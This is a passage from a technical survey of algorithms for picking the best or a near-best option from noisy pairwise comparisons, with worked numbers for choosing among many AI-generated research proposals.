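The tolerance does help when only the options below the best are nearly tied. Falahatgar and colleagues simulated 15 options in which the best beat each of the others 60% of the time, while the others were separated by gaps of 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. A rival procedure, which tried to determine the better option in each pair it compared, needed far more comparisons as those gaps shrank. KNOCKOUT's count stayed the same because it advanced one option from each nearly tied pair without determining which was better.

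According to the review of earlier results in Wang and Ding, strong transitivity alone, of the two conditions, is enough to find a near-best option with a number of comparisons proportional to n. When the only guarantee is that the higher-ranked option in each pair wins more than half the time, a procedure can need on the order of n² comparisons.

### Finding the best and showing good options along the way

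Much of the work on unequal gaps is about "dueling bandits", learning problems in which the learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one won. The name extends that of the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler must learn which of several slot machines pays best by playing them.

The learner can have either of two aims, which call for different procedures. In identification, the aim is to name the best option after as few comparisons as possible, with failure probability at most δ. In regret minimisation, the aim is to learn while mostly showing good options. For example, a news app that learns by showing stories to readers annoys them each time it shows poor ones. Wang and Ding measure regret in two ways. Weak regret counts the comparisons in which neither option is the best one. Strong regret counts every comparison except a comparison of the best option with itself.

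Weak regret can stop growing once the learner has found the best option, because the learner can then include that option in every pair and keep testing others against it. Strong regret over T rounds must grow in proportion to log T if the learner is to do well on every possible set of options. Neither measure provides a rule for when to stop making comparisons.

Choosing a grant proposal is an identification problem. A bad proposal takes the reviewer about as long to read as a good one, and comparing the winner with itself would be pointless. A procedure with low regret may still be useful if the options are already in service, as with two versions of a web page, but its published guarantee does not give the number of comparisons the grant reviewer would need.

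### The sum over the losing options

Let Δ_i now stand for the gap between the best option and option i. If settling a pair takes about 1/Δ² comparisons, and each losing option must lose convincingly at least once, the natural guess for the total is

$$\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\,\sum_{i \neq \text{best}} \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2},$$

up to a constant factor. Ren and colleagues proved in 2020 that this is nearly right under the two conditions on gaps. Their procedure works in passes:

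1. Set a threshold, 1/2 in the first pass and half the previous value in each later one.
2. Find an option that is close to the best, with a tolerance of one third of the threshold.
3. Compare every remaining option with it, and discard those that appear to lose to the best by more than the threshold.
4. Repeat until one option is left.

The procedure usually eliminates an option with a gap of 0.4 in an early pass, when it makes few comparisons and its estimates are rough. An option with a gap of 0.01 stays for several more passes, each using about four times as many comparisons per option as the one before. The procedure doesn't require the gaps as input, and it returns the exact best option with probability at least 1 − δ.

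Its expected number of comparisons exceeds the sum only because ln(1/δ) becomes ln(1/δ) + ln ln(1/Δ_i). At δ = 0.05, the added ln ln(1/Δ_i) is smaller than ln(1/δ) unless a gap is below about two in a billion. Ren and colleagues also proved that under Thurstone's model every procedure needs at least a constant times the sum. Their proof does not cover every individual set of gaps, and the bound is false for some. Their earlier paper gives an example with three options in which comparisons with the third reveal the order of the top two much faster than 1/Δ² suggests.

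The effect of unequal gaps is large. Consider two sets of 1,000 options:

| Gaps between the best option and its 999 rivals | Sum of 1/Δ² |
|---|---|
| All 999 rivals have Δ = 0.1 | 999 × 100 = 99,900 |
| 990 rivals have Δ = 0.4 and 9 have Δ = 0.1 | 990 × 6.25 + 9 × 100 ≈ 7,090 |

Both sets have the same smallest gap, so a bound that uses only the smallest gap is the same for both. The sum is 14 times smaller for the second set. Each close rival adds 100 to the sum and each clearly bad option adds 6.25, so one close rival adds as much as 16 bad options.

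To convert these sums roughly into comparisons, one can apply the equal-error formula ln(1/δ)/D to each rival separately. At δ = 0.05, it gives about 37 comparisons for a rival with Δ = 0.1 and 1.7 for one with Δ = 0.4. The first set then takes around 36,900 comparisons and the second around 2,000, or two per option. A procedure that has to discover the gaps will need several times more, as the open-ended test showed. The ratio between the two sets should still be large, so a person whose AI system produces many plainly bad proposals and a few good ones should need far fewer comparisons than one whose proposals are all close in quality.

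### When the only assumption is a Condorcet winner

Strong transitivity implies that each losing option does worst against the best one. Without it, a losing option may be quicker to rule out by comparing it with some other option. Suppose the best option A beats B only 51% of the time, but C beats B 90% of the time. The judge can show that B is not the Condorcet winner by settling C against B, which takes on the order of 1/0.4² = 6.25 comparisons, whereas settling A against B takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000. This could happen among research proposals if C pursues the same idea as B and does it better, while A pursues a different idea that reviewers find hard to weigh against either.

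But nobody knows in advance that C is the option to use. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, work out how many comparisons it takes to find out. They assume only that a Condorcet winner exists, so the other options may beat one another in cycles.

For each losing option i, choose a number s_i and let g_i be the gap by which option i loses to its s_i-th strongest opponent. At least s_i opponents then beat it by g_i or more. The cost has two parts. Certification means making sure that option i really does lose to the opponent found for it:

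$$\text{certification} = \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\sum_{i \neq \text{best}} \frac{1}{g_i^2}.$$

Exploration means finding such an opponent among the n options:

$$\text{exploration} = \sum_{i \neq \text{best}} \frac{n}{s_i\, g_i^2} \;+\; \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\,\max_{i \neq \text{best}} \frac{n}{s_i\, g_i^2}.$$

If s_i of the n opponents are strong enough, a random opponent is strong enough with probability s_i/n. The judge therefore expects to try about n/s_i opponents, and recognising whether each is strong enough takes about 1/g_i² comparisons. With a small s_i, certification takes fewer comparisons because the judge uses only the very strongest opponents, but exploration takes more. The procedure does not need to know the best choice of s_i. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons it uses is at most the smaller of two totals: the sum over direct comparisons with the best option, or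 the total for certification and exploration with the best choice of the s_i.

Suppose the best of 1,000 options beats every rival 51% of the time, and each rival loses 90% of the time to each of 100 other rivals, which is possible if the rivals form a large cycle. At δ = 0.05, the direct route takes 999 × 10,000 × ln 20, or about 30 million comparisons. With s_i = 100 for every rival, certification takes about 19,000 comparisons and exploration about 63,000, for a total of 82,000, less than 1/300 of the direct route's total. If each rival had only one strong opponent, exploration would take over 6 million comparisons, and the total would be about a fifth of the direct route's.

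These numbers compare the routes but don't estimate how many comparisons to budget for, because the proven bound includes logarithmic factors. One of them is raised to the sixth power, and (ln 1,000)⁶ is about 109,000. In simulations, Saad and colleagues gave each method a fixed multiplier to compensate for such conservative constants. Their procedure then used fewer comparisons than an older method that relies on the direct route. Between 100 and 900 options, its count also grew more slowly than that of a method that explores first and verifies afterwards.

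The procedure removes the lowest-scoring eighth of the remaining options in each round. Part of an option's score comes from searching all n options for one that beats it by a wide margin. Using only this part could remove the best option, which may be nearly tied with another option and so score close to zero. The other part measures how the option does against the remaining options that it does worst against, roughly between the lowest eighth and the lowest quarter of its results. The Condorcet winner is still ahead in these matchups, while many other options are behind. If the final evidence is too weak, the procedure doubles its budget and starts again.

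Saad and colleagues also prove that exploration is unavoidable. For any procedure, they can keep the sizes of each losing option's defeats but rearrange which opponents it loses to, so that the procedure has to search for the informative pairs. The resulting lower bound matches the number of comparisons needed for certification and exploration, up to logarithmic factors. When strong transitivity holds, the direct route is already the best one, and the new procedure's only advantage is that it works without that assumption.

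For very small δ, the number of comparisons that suffices with probability 1 − δ can exceed the average number by a factor as large as n. A procedure can be quick in most runs but occasionally take very long because it is slow to find one rival's strong opponent. Someone booking reviewers needs to plan for these long runs.

### What the tree-guided method adds

Wang and Ding also avoid assuming transitivity, but in exchange they use a simpler and coarser measure of difficulty. Their method starts with any option as champion and divides the others into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It runs a knockout within each block, using the open-ended test for every match, and the winner of the block then plays the current champion. The method returns the champion after the last block.

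The blocks come from a fixed binary tree, hence the name. Half of the permitted failure probability goes to the blocks in proportion to their size, and the other half is split evenly among the matches against the champion. This division keeps the total proportional to n. The proof has to follow only the Condorcet winner, which enters in one block and must win each match from then on. A wrong result between two losing options does no harm, and neither does a cycle among them. The expected number of comparisons is at most a constant times

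$$\frac{n}{\Delta_{\min}^2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \ln\frac{1}{\Delta_{\min}} + 1\right).$$

Here Δ_min is the smallest gap between any two options, including two that have no chance of winning. This is a serious weakness because a large set from one AI system probably contains some mediocre proposals that are nearly identical, and the open-ended test could use 137,000 comparisons on one such pair. In a simulation that held the best option's gap at 0.30, the average number of comparisons grew by a factor of about 4.6 each time Δ_min halved.

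The remedy is to cap each match, as KNOCKOUT does. If the person knows that the best option beats every rival by at least g, the judge can stop after

$$\frac{1}{2g^2}\ln\frac{4}{\delta}$$

comparisons and keep whichever option has more wins. For g = 0.1 and an error of 5%, the cap is 220. Matches that involve the best option still come out right with the required probability, and all other matches end soon enough, even exact ties. The total is then at most a constant times n/g² · (ln(1/δ) + 1) in every run, not merely on average. But people seldom know g, and the authors leave open how to learn it along the way without losing the guarantee.

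The tree adds little if the only goal is to name the best option. Wang and Ding prove the same kind of bound for a plain knockout with the open-ended test, and in their simulations the tree used 10% to 20% more comparisons than that knockout. The tree's advantage is that the same first stage also works when the goal is to minimize weak or strong regret. A grant reviewer can conclude from the paper that a knockout does not depend on a consistent ranking of the losers, provided one option beats all the rest by a clear margin.

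### More options, closer finalists

The second set of 1,000 options had nine that were nearly as good as the best. Whether that is realistic depends on how quality varies among the options, and the top options tend to be closer together in larger sets.

Suppose the quality of each option is an independent draw from a normal distribution. Measure distances in standard deviations of quality. The best of n options lies about √(2 ln n) above the average. At a height x well above the average, the proportion of options that lie higher still falls by a factor of roughly e^(−xt) over a further distance t. The distances between neighbours near the top therefore behave like those in an exponential distribution with mean 1/x, and the expected distance between the top two is roughly

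$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln n}}.$$

This gives 0.33 for 100 options, 0.27 for 1,000 and 0.19 for a million. The exact values, shown in the table below, are slightly larger.

The conversion from distance to error rates assumes that the judge follows Thurstone's model and that impressions of any one option vary as much as true quality varies across options. Under these assumptions, the third and fourth columns apply to a pair at the average distance. The last column compares the best option's lead in quality over the runner-up with its lead over an average option.

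| Options | Average distance between the top two | Best beats runner-up | Judgments to settle them with 5% error | Loss from taking the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 65% | about 30 | 35% |
| 100 | 0.36 | 60% | about 65 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 58% | about 100 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.20 | 56% | about 215 | 4% |

The final choice gets harder as the set grows, but slowly, and a mistake there matters less and less. The rest of the set contributes more to the total. If the 1,000 options sit at their expected positions, the sum of 1/Δ² for this judge is about 5,000, of which the runner-up contributes only about 154. Most rivals are so far behind the best that they contribute little more than 4 each, the minimum, since no gap can exceed 1/2. A normally distributed set is therefore even easier than the second of the two examples.

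Some sets are much harder than the average one. The distance between the top two options is roughly exponentially distributed, so in about one set in ten it is less than a tenth of its average. At exactly a tenth, with 1,000 options, the gap Δ between the top two is about 0.008, and the runner-up alone adds about 15,000 to the sum, three times as much as an entire typical set. Finding the exact best option would then take some 10,000 judgments to separate the top two with 5% error, even though the runner-up is worse by less than 1% of the best option's lead over an average one. Smaller distances are likely enough that the average of 1/Δ² over all possible sets is infinite.

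## Proven savings from accepting a near-best option or using known features

Someone who would accept any proposal in the top 1% does not have to separate nearly equal finalists and can leave most proposals unread.

### How many options to draw

Suppose the judge never errs, and draws options at random from a very large set. Each option has a 99% chance of falling outside the top 1%, so s options all fall outside it with probability 0.99ˢ. To keep this at or below 5%, s must satisfy

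$$s \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.07.$$

So 299 options are enough, and finding the best of them takes 298 comparisons. These numbers don't depend on the size of the full set, so a person choosing among ten million proposals needs no more comparisons than one choosing among 100,000.

| Target | Options to draw for 95% | Options to draw for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 29 | 44 |
| Top 5% | 59 | 90 |
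| Top 1% | 299 | 459 |
| Top 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Smaller sets need slightly fewer draws, because each poor option that leaves the set improves the odds for the next draw. If k of the n options are good enough, the chance that a sample of s contains at least one of them is

$$1 - \binom{n-k}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}.$$

For the top 1% with 95% probability, this gives 258 options out of 1,000, 294 out of 10,000 and 299 out of a million.

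The draw has to be random. If an AI system lists its most conventional proposals first, the first 299 are not a random sample. But if the same process generates each proposal independently, any 299 will do, and the person could have asked for only 299.

### The best use of a fixed number of comparisons

Wu (2026), in *Quantum ordinal optimization under a fixed comparison budget*, proves that with q exact comparisons, for any q below n, the best plan is to draw q + 1 options at random and run a knockout among them. Most of the paper concerns quantum computers, but this theorem is about ordinary comparisons. The formula above, with s = q + 1, gives the chance of ending with one of the k highest ranked options.

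The proof treats two options as linked if the judge has compared them or if a chain of comparisons connects them. A procedure that makes q comparisons can link the option it returns to at most q others. The comparisons can involve up to 2q options if they form separate pairs, but comparisons outside the returned option's group give no information about how that group ranks in the full set. The group's ranks are still a random selection from all n. The returned option can at most be the best of its group, so it does no better than the best of q + 1 random options.

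The table applies the formula to 1,000 proposals and a faultless judge.

| Comparisons | Winner in top 5% | Winner in top 1% | Winner is the best | Average rank of winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 11% | 1.1% | 83 |
| 50 | 93% | 41% | 5.1% | 19 |
| 100 | 99.6% | 66% | 10.1% | 10 |
| 257 | over 99.9% | 95% | 25.8% | 4 |
| 999 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Someone who only wants a good proposal gets most of the benefit from the first 50 comparisons. The chance of finding the best proposal grows linearly with the number of comparisons, and reaches certainty only when the judge has looked at every proposal.

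### Sampling with an unreliable judge

The same approach works when the judge errs, but it needs a somewhat larger sample and a noisy knockout. Suppose p is 0.3 again and the goal is to find a top-1% option with 95% probability. A sample of 384 options contains one at least 97.9% of the time, and the knockout with rising leads finds the best option in the sample about 97.5% of the time. The plan therefore succeeds at least 95.4% of the time, and somewhat more often in practice, because the sample usually contains several top-1% options and any of them will do. It takes about 5,600 comparisons on average.

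For 1,024 options the saving is modest, since the sample takes 5,600 comparisons and a full knockout of the same kind finds the exact best option with 15,100. For a million options, the sample still takes 5,600, while the full knockout takes about 15 million.

But the plan becomes wasteful when the person wants to be very sure. To cut the failure probability from 5% to 0.1%, the sample must grow from 384 options to 757, and the number of comparisons per option from about 15 to about 27. The total is then around 21,000. Both numbers grow with log(1/δ), once because the sample must contain a good option and once because the knockout must not lose it. Their product is of order

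$$\frac{n}{k}\,\log^2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

*Approximate Selection with Unreliable Comparisons in Optimal Expected Time* (Huang, Liu and Rutschman, 2022) calls the general form of this plan the intuitive approach and notes that removing the extra logarithm is nontrivial.

Leucci and Liu (2018), in *A Nearly Optimal Algorithm for Approximate Minimum Selection with Unreliable Comparisons*, had largely done that work for options near the top. Their first version covered only a failure probability of 1/n and left a small gap when k was a large share of n. The later journal version, *Approximate Minimum Selection with Unreliable Comparisons*, covers other failure probabilities and closes the gap for the average count. Its procedure has three steps:

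1. Draw a group of 3n/k options at random, which is 300 for the top 1%, and run a noisy knockout that finds the group's best option 90% of the time. Do this for 240 ln(2/δ) groups.
2. Collect the winners. A group has no top-k option less than 5% of the time, so each winner is in the top k with probability above 5/6. Except with probability δ/2, at least three quarters of the winners are then in the top k.
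3. Pick a winner at random and compare it repeatedly with other winners, also picked at random. Accept it if it wins most of these comparisons, and otherwise try another.

The third step works because the judge only needs a winner outside the bottom quarter, not the best option. Once each comparison is repeated enough to bring its error rate down to 1/16, a winner from the top third beats a random rival more than 60% of the time, while one from the bottom quarter does so less than 40% of the time. Telling these two cases apart takes on the order of log(1/δ) comparisons. Each further attempt uses a slightly longer test, so that the chances of accepting a bad winner add up to less than the permitted failure probability.

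The logarithm now enters the main cost only once. Each group's knockout may fail 10% of the time whatever δ is, so the number of comparisons per option stays constant and only the number of groups grows. The theorem states that the procedure returns one of the k highest ranked options with probability at least 1 − δ, using on average at most a constant times

$$\frac{n}{k}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

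comparisons. The range that matters is δ below 1 − k/n, because at or above that value a random pick with no comparisons already succeeds often enough. A variant also limits the comparisons in every single run, at the price of an extra term of order log(1/δ) · log log(1/δ). For the top 1%, that term is negligible at any δ a person would choose.

No procedure can do better by more than a constant factor, as long as δ is not too close to 1 − k/n. For k up to half of n and δ up to 1/4, the proof starts with n/k options and replaces each with k identical copies. The top k of these n options are all copies of the best original option, so a procedure that finds any of the top k has found the best of the original set. Finding that best option requires on the order of (n/k) log(1/δ) comparisons, by the bound of Feige and colleagues.

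Leucci and Liu found it surprising that errors add so few comparisons. Even a judge who never errs needs a sample of order (n/k) log(1/δ), provided the full set is larger than that, so an unreliable judge needs only a constant factor more comparisons.

At δ = 0.05, though, that constant means the procedure needs far more comparisons than the plain sample. As written, it draws 886 groups of 300 options and would take about three million comparisons at p = 0.3, compared with 5,600 for the plain sample of 384. The constants were chosen to make the proof easy, and careful tuning would lower them a great deal, but someone content with 95% confidence has little reason to use anything more elaborate than the plain sample.

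The saving is also specific to the top of the ranking. Huang and colleagues show that finding a benchmark proposal within 1% of the median rank takes on the order of ½ · 100² · log(1/δ) comparisons, versus 100 · log(1/δ) for one in the top 1%. A sample's median differs from the true median by about one over the square root of the sample size, so halving the tolerance requires a sample four times as large.

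### What a sample leaves out

Sampling means the person will probably never see the best option. The chance of missing it is 74% for a sample of 258 proposals from 1,000, and 99.97% for a sample of 299 from a million.

The quality lost by reading only a sample depends on how quality varies near the top, which a guarantee about rank doesn't measure. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 options is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a random 258 of them is 2.83 above it. Reading only those 258 saves about three quarters of the reading and loses about an eighth of the possible improvement over an average option. The loss is larger with a million options, where the best is on average 4.86 standard deviations above the mean and the best of a random 299 is 2.88 above it.

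Suppose instead that one proposal in the thousand would found a new field and the other 999 are about equally useful. A sample of 258 has a 26% chance of including that proposal and otherwise misses almost all the available value, even though its guarantee of a top-1% proposal still holds. Research ideas may well be closer to this case than to the normal curve. An ε-based guarantee such as KNOCKOUT's protects against this loss if judges recognise the outstanding proposal, but only because the procedure looks at every option.

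### Inferring answers from known features

Known features can take the place of comparisons. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) illustrates this with an optician, who finds the right lens among millions of possible prescriptions by asking a patient a handful of times whether the new lens is better or worse. Prescriptions vary along a few dimensions, so each answer rules out many lenses that the patient has never tried.

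In their model, every option is a point in a space with d known dimensions. For research proposals, these might be cost, duration, team size, technical risk and distance from existing work. The person has an ideal point in that space and prefers whichever of two options is closer to it. The options' positions are known from the start, so the comparisons are needed only to locate the ideal point.

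For any two options there is a boundary of points equally far from both, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. A comparison reveals on which side of this boundary the ideal point lies. The boundaries for all n(n − 1)/2 pairs cut the space into cells, and within one cell the order of the options by distance never changes. Each cell is therefore one possible ranking, and for large n the number of cells is about

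$$\frac{n^{2d}}{2^d\, d!}.$$

For n = 1,000 and d = 5 this is 10³⁰/3,840, or about 2.6 × 10²⁶. Each answer at best halves the number of possible rankings, so a full ranking needs at least 88 answers, compared with 8,530 without the features.

A simple procedure from Jamieson and Nowak comes close to this minimum. It adds the options one at a time in random order and compares each new option with every earlier one, asking the person only if the earlier answers leave the outcome open. An outcome is open only if the boundary between the two options passes through the cell that contains the ideal point. Once k options are in place, the chance of this is at most a constant times 2d/k², because one boundary crosses only about that share of the cells. With k earlier options to compare against, the new one requires about 2d/k questions, up to the constant. Summing over k from 1 to n gives a total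 of order d log n.

This average treats all possible rankings as equally likely. Even in two dimensions, some arrangements have a cell that borders on n − 1 boundaries, in which case the person has to answer at least n − 1 questions. In simulations with 100 random points in up to 100 dimensions, the procedure never needed more than twice the minimum number of questions. If that also holds for 1,000 options and five dimensions, about 176 exact answers would be enough to rank the entire set, fewer than the 257 needed to find a top-1% option by sampling.

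The choice of questions is essential. Asking about 435,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs, chosen at random, would give at most an even chance of determining the ranking, because the sample must include every one of the few pairs whose boundaries enclose the right cell.

When the judge errs independently, the procedure can repeat each question. With p = 0.3, asking until one side leads by ten takes about 25 comparisons per question and gives the wrong answer 0.02% of the time. For 176 questions, that is about 4,400 comparisons, with a failure probability below 4%. Jamieson and Nowak prove a more conservative bound for a fixed majority vote, which requires 162 judgments per question, or about 28,500 in all. The knockout with rising leads takes 15,100 comparisons and finds only the best option, so the features help a great deal if they describe what the person wants.

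### When the features miss what matters

The procedure needs so few questions because it infers nearly all of the 499,500 answers. If the person cares about originality and no feature measures it, the inferred answers will be wrong wherever originality determines the person's preference, and more questions of the same kind won't correct them.

The procedure also gives the person no warning if the features are wrong. It asks a question only when both answers are compatible with some ideal point, so no answer can contradict the model. Testing the features requires asking some questions whose answers the model already implies and counting the disagreements. These questions need repetition too, because a judge with p = 0.3 will contradict even a perfect model three times in ten.

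Jamieson and Nowak met this problem in their own data, which recorded people's judgments of how similar 100 sounds were to one another. They placed the sounds on maps of two and three dimensions, fitted as closely as possible to those same judgments. The two-dimensional map still contradicted 23% of the comparisons derived from the judgments, and the three-dimensional map 21%. Some of this must be human error rather than a missing dimension, but the two cannot be separated in these data. The procedure requested an average of 14.5% of the comparisons with the two-dimensional map and 18.5% with the three-dimensional one. Its rankings disagreed with 31% and 29% of all the comparisons, respectively, which is fairly close to the best the maps allowed.

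A rough calculation shows how much is lost when the features don't fully determine a proposal's value. Suppose they account for half of the variance in value, the other half is unrelated to them, and both parts are normally distributed. The proposal that looks best of 1,000 by its features then has a true value that is, on average, 3.24 × √0.5, or 2.29, standard deviations above the mean. A person who read about 55 randomly drawn proposals and correctly picked the best would do as well, on average, as one who knew five features perfectly for all 1,000.

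Adding features reduces this risk but increases the number of answers needed. With 100 dimensions, fully ranking 1,000 options takes at least about 1,360 answers, more than the 999 that a judge who makes no mistakes needs to find the best option without features. With 999 or more dimensions, the 1,000 options could be in any order, so knowing the features saves no answers. The method therefore suits choices that depend on a few measurable qualities, which is more true of lenses than of research proposals.

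### Showing more than two options at once

If a judge who never makes mistakes picks the best of four options, each answer eliminates three. Finding the best of 1,000 options then takes 333 questions, instead of the 999 needed when comparing two at a time.

Noise removes much of this advantage. In a 2019 paper on exact ranking, Ren and colleagues studied questions with any number of options under the multinomial logit model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula. Each option has a score, and the judge picks it with probability equal to its score divided by the total score of the options shown. They proved that a full ranking requires, in the worst case, as many of these questions as pairwise comparisons, up to a constant factor. The judge names only one favourite per question, however many options it shows, and the proof counts how many times options must be named before their order is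 clear.

In the same model, suppose the goal is only to find the best option, which beats each rival at odds of 7 to 3. When the judge chooses among it and three rivals, it gets 7/16 of the choices, or 44%, and each rival gets 19%. For small δ, ruling out all three rivals takes about 4.7 ln(1/δ) of these four-option questions, compared with 8.9 ln(1/δ) questions if the judge compares the best option with each rival separately. The judge answers roughly half as many questions but reads twice as many options each time, so the total reading is slightly greater. Larger displays help less and less. At these odds they can never reduce the number of questions by more than a factor of 10/3, while the reading per question keeps growing.

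Four-way questions therefore save time if the judge remembers the options from one question to the next, or if answering takes longer than reading. With long proposals, reading probably takes most of the time.

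## Limits when repeating a comparison repeats the error

The procedures described so far overcome errors by asking about the same pair again, which works only if the second answer can differ from the first. A reviewer may remember the first answer and repeat it. Even a reviewer who has forgotten it may misread a proposal's budget the same way again. Asking other reviewers adds little if they all share the same bias.

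The earlier guarantees then fail, and the failure is easy to misread. In the knockout with rising leads among 1,024 options, an option needs a lead of five to win a first-round match and a lead of fourteen to win the final. If a judge with p = 0.3 repeats every first answer, all matches end as early as possible, and the tournament takes 6,128 comparisons instead of about 15,100. The best option wins 2.8% of the time instead of 97.5%, just as if the judge had answered once per match. The warning sign is that every match is unanimous, whereas only about 17% of first-round matches would be if errors were independent.

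### Three options at the top

Suppose A, B and C are the three best options, almost equal in quality and ranked in that order. The judge always gives the same answer about a given pair, and is wrong about exactly one of the three pairs.

| Pair the judge gets wrong | Judge's answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | A beats B and C | A wins |
| A and B | B beats A and C | B wins, with no sign of an error |
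| A and C | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | A cycle, with one win each |

If the error is equally likely to fall on any of the three pairs, and the person picks at random when the answers form a cycle, A wins with probability 1/3 + 1/9, or 44%. Asking about each pair 1,000 times gives the same answer 1,000 times, so A's chance stays at 44%.

Comparisons with lower-ranked options may help find the best of A, B and C under other error models, but they don't under the equal-error model, because all three beat any lower option with the same probability. Suppose each pair has one fixed answer, wrong with probability 0.3 independently of the other pairs. A, the best option, beats both B and C 49% of the time. The three form a cycle 21% of the time, and a guess is then right in one case out of three. So even a person who knew which three options were the top three would find the best one only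 56% of the time. If nothing else distinguishes the options, no procedure can do better with 1,024 of them, even after comparing all 523,776 pairs, so none can reach the 95% target of the earlier examples.

Comparisons with lower options do help if better options beat them more often. Suppose A beats each of 1,000 lower options with probability 80%, and C beats each with probability 79%. On average, A gets ten more wins than C, but the difference has a standard deviation of about 18, so A finishes ahead about 71% of the time. It therefore takes 2,000 comparisons to correct one wrong answer with 71% reliability. Even that requires errors on different pairs to be unrelated. If the judge prefers C to A because of C's confident prose, C will also get undeserved wins against the lower options, and the extra comparisons will reinforce the mistake.

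### What one answer per pair can recover

Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, worked out how much of the true order can be recovered when only one answer is available for each pair. They assume that each answer is right with probability at least 1/2 + Δ and that errors on different pairs are independent. In one of their examples, experts compare items by importance, with a single expert for each pair. The method looks for the order that contradicts the fewest answers. If the error rate is the same for every pair, this is also the most likely order given the answers.

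They proved that with high probability this order is close to the true one. The options' distances from their true ranks add up to at most a constant times n, so the average distance does not grow with n. No option is more than a constant times log n places from its true rank. A person can therefore be fairly sure that a shortlist whose length is of order log n contains the best option, but can't reliably pick it out using the comparisons.

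The proof first considers an order that reverses d pairs of the true one. It can fit the answers at least as well as the true order only if at least half of the d answers are wrong, which has probability at most

$$e^{-2d\Delta^2}.$$

An order far from the true one reverses many pairs, so the chance that it fits the comparisons as well as the true order is tiny. There are many such orders, but the chance that any of them fits as well is still small. Similarly, for the best option to end up m places too low, it must lose about half of its comparisons with the m options ranked above it, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially in m.

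Braverman and Mossel do this with only a constant times n log n comparisons, rather than comparing every pair, for any fixed error rate below 1/2. They insert the options one at a time into a growing list, using a search that repeatedly halves the part of the list where the new option could belong. Where an earlier procedure would repeat a comparison with one option, this one compares the new option with several different options that are close together in the list. Because the method uses neighbours in place of repetition, it cannot reliably order the neighbours themselves.

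Choosing each pair in light of earlier answers matters here, because most random pairs are too far apart in the ranking to help order two neighbours. *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) analyses the case where N pairs are drawn at random from n options. The largest error in rank is at most of order n²/N, times log n · log log n. With 30,000 random comparisons among 1,024 options, n²/N is about 35 places before the logarithms are included.

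A simpler method is to compare all pairs and choose the option with the most wins. The option of rank r can expect

$$(n-r)(1-p) + (r-1)p$$

wins, which falls by only 1 − 2p from one rank to the next. With 1,024 options and p = 0.3, the best option can expect 716 wins and the option ranked 50th about 696, while each count fluctuates by about 15. Addanki, Galhotra and Saha (2021), in *How to Design Robust Algorithms using Noisy Comparison Oracle*, proved that the winner's rank is at most of order √(n log(1/δ)) with probability 1 − δ. A normal approximation suggests that the winner in this example is the true best about 6% of the time and ranks around 16th on average. Counting wins is less accurate than finding the most likely order because it gives a win over the worst option as much weight as a win over a close rival.

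### A faster way to sort

The method of Braverman and Mossel uses few comparisons but is impractical to run. According to *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025), its running time is bounded by a power of n whose exponent is roughly 110,525/(1 − 2p)⁴, or about 850,000 for p = 0.2.

Geissmann and colleagues introduce a procedure called RiffleSort, which takes on the order of n log n steps, including the comparisons. It starts with a random group of about √n options and adds the rest in batches, roughly doubling the list each time. A search using noisy comparisons finds each new option's approximate place in the list. After each batch, a second routine corrects the disorder that the batch introduced. It divides the list into short stretches, estimates each option's position from its comparisons with options in nearby stretches,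 sorts by those estimates, and repeats with shorter stretches.

The result is as close to the true order as Braverman and Mossel's, up to constant factors. The proof requires p below 1/4 when all pairs have the same error rate, and below 1/11 when the person knows only an upper limit on the error rates. It therefore doesn't cover the running example of p = 0.3. It is an open problem whether order n log n steps are enough for every p below 1/2.

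They also proved that no procedure can do better than this, apart from constants. For two options whose ranks differ by d, any procedure puts them in the wrong order with probability at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{2d-1}.$$

At p = 0.3, this is 21% for neighbours, 4% for options two places apart, and 0.02% for options five places apart. A large set has so many pairs that some unlikely reversals still happen, which is why the largest error has to grow with log n.

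These theorems describe how errors grow in very large sets, but they are almost uninformative for a set of 1,000. At p = 0.3, the condition in Braverman and Mossel's proof allows an average error of about 260 places, compared with 341 for 1,024 options in random order. The corresponding bound for RiffleSort is at least 4.9 million places per option. At p = 0.2, the lower bound is 64 places in total across the 1,024 options. The true error is probably much nearer the lower bound, but only simulations or real data could show how near.

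### A judge who cannot see small differences

The models above assume that a judge is at least slightly more likely to be right than wrong on every pair. *Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons* (Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) drops this assumption for close pairs. Its judge is always right when two options differ by more than a fixed amount, taken here as one unit of quality, and may answer anything otherwise. The idea comes from the "just noticeable difference" in psychology, the smallest difference a person can reliably detect. Repeating a comparison doesn't help in this model, so the paper's procedures never ask about the same pair twice.

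The aim is now to return an option within k units of the best. If the judge compares all pairs, the option with the most wins is always within two units of the best. Suppose an option is more than two units below the best. Everything it beats is at most one unit above it, and so more than one unit below the best. The best option therefore beats all of those options and the lower option as well, so it has at least one more win.

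No procedure can guarantee an option less than two units below the best. In the earlier example with options worth 0, 1 and 2, every procedure could return the worst option a third of the time. Acharya and colleagues show that this can happen more often in larger sets. When one option is worth 2, half of the others are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the judge's answers can give every option the same number of wins and make them all look alike. Any procedure then returns an option worth 0 almost half of the time.

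Comparing all pairs is wasteful, however. Ajtai and colleagues give the same two-unit guarantee with at most 2n^(3/2) comparisons, or 65,536 for 1,024 options:

1. Take any √n of the remaining options, compare all pairs among them, and find the one with the most wins.
2. Compare that option with all the others that remain, and discard those that lose to it.
3. Repeat until at most √n options remain, then compare all pairs among those and return the one with the most wins.

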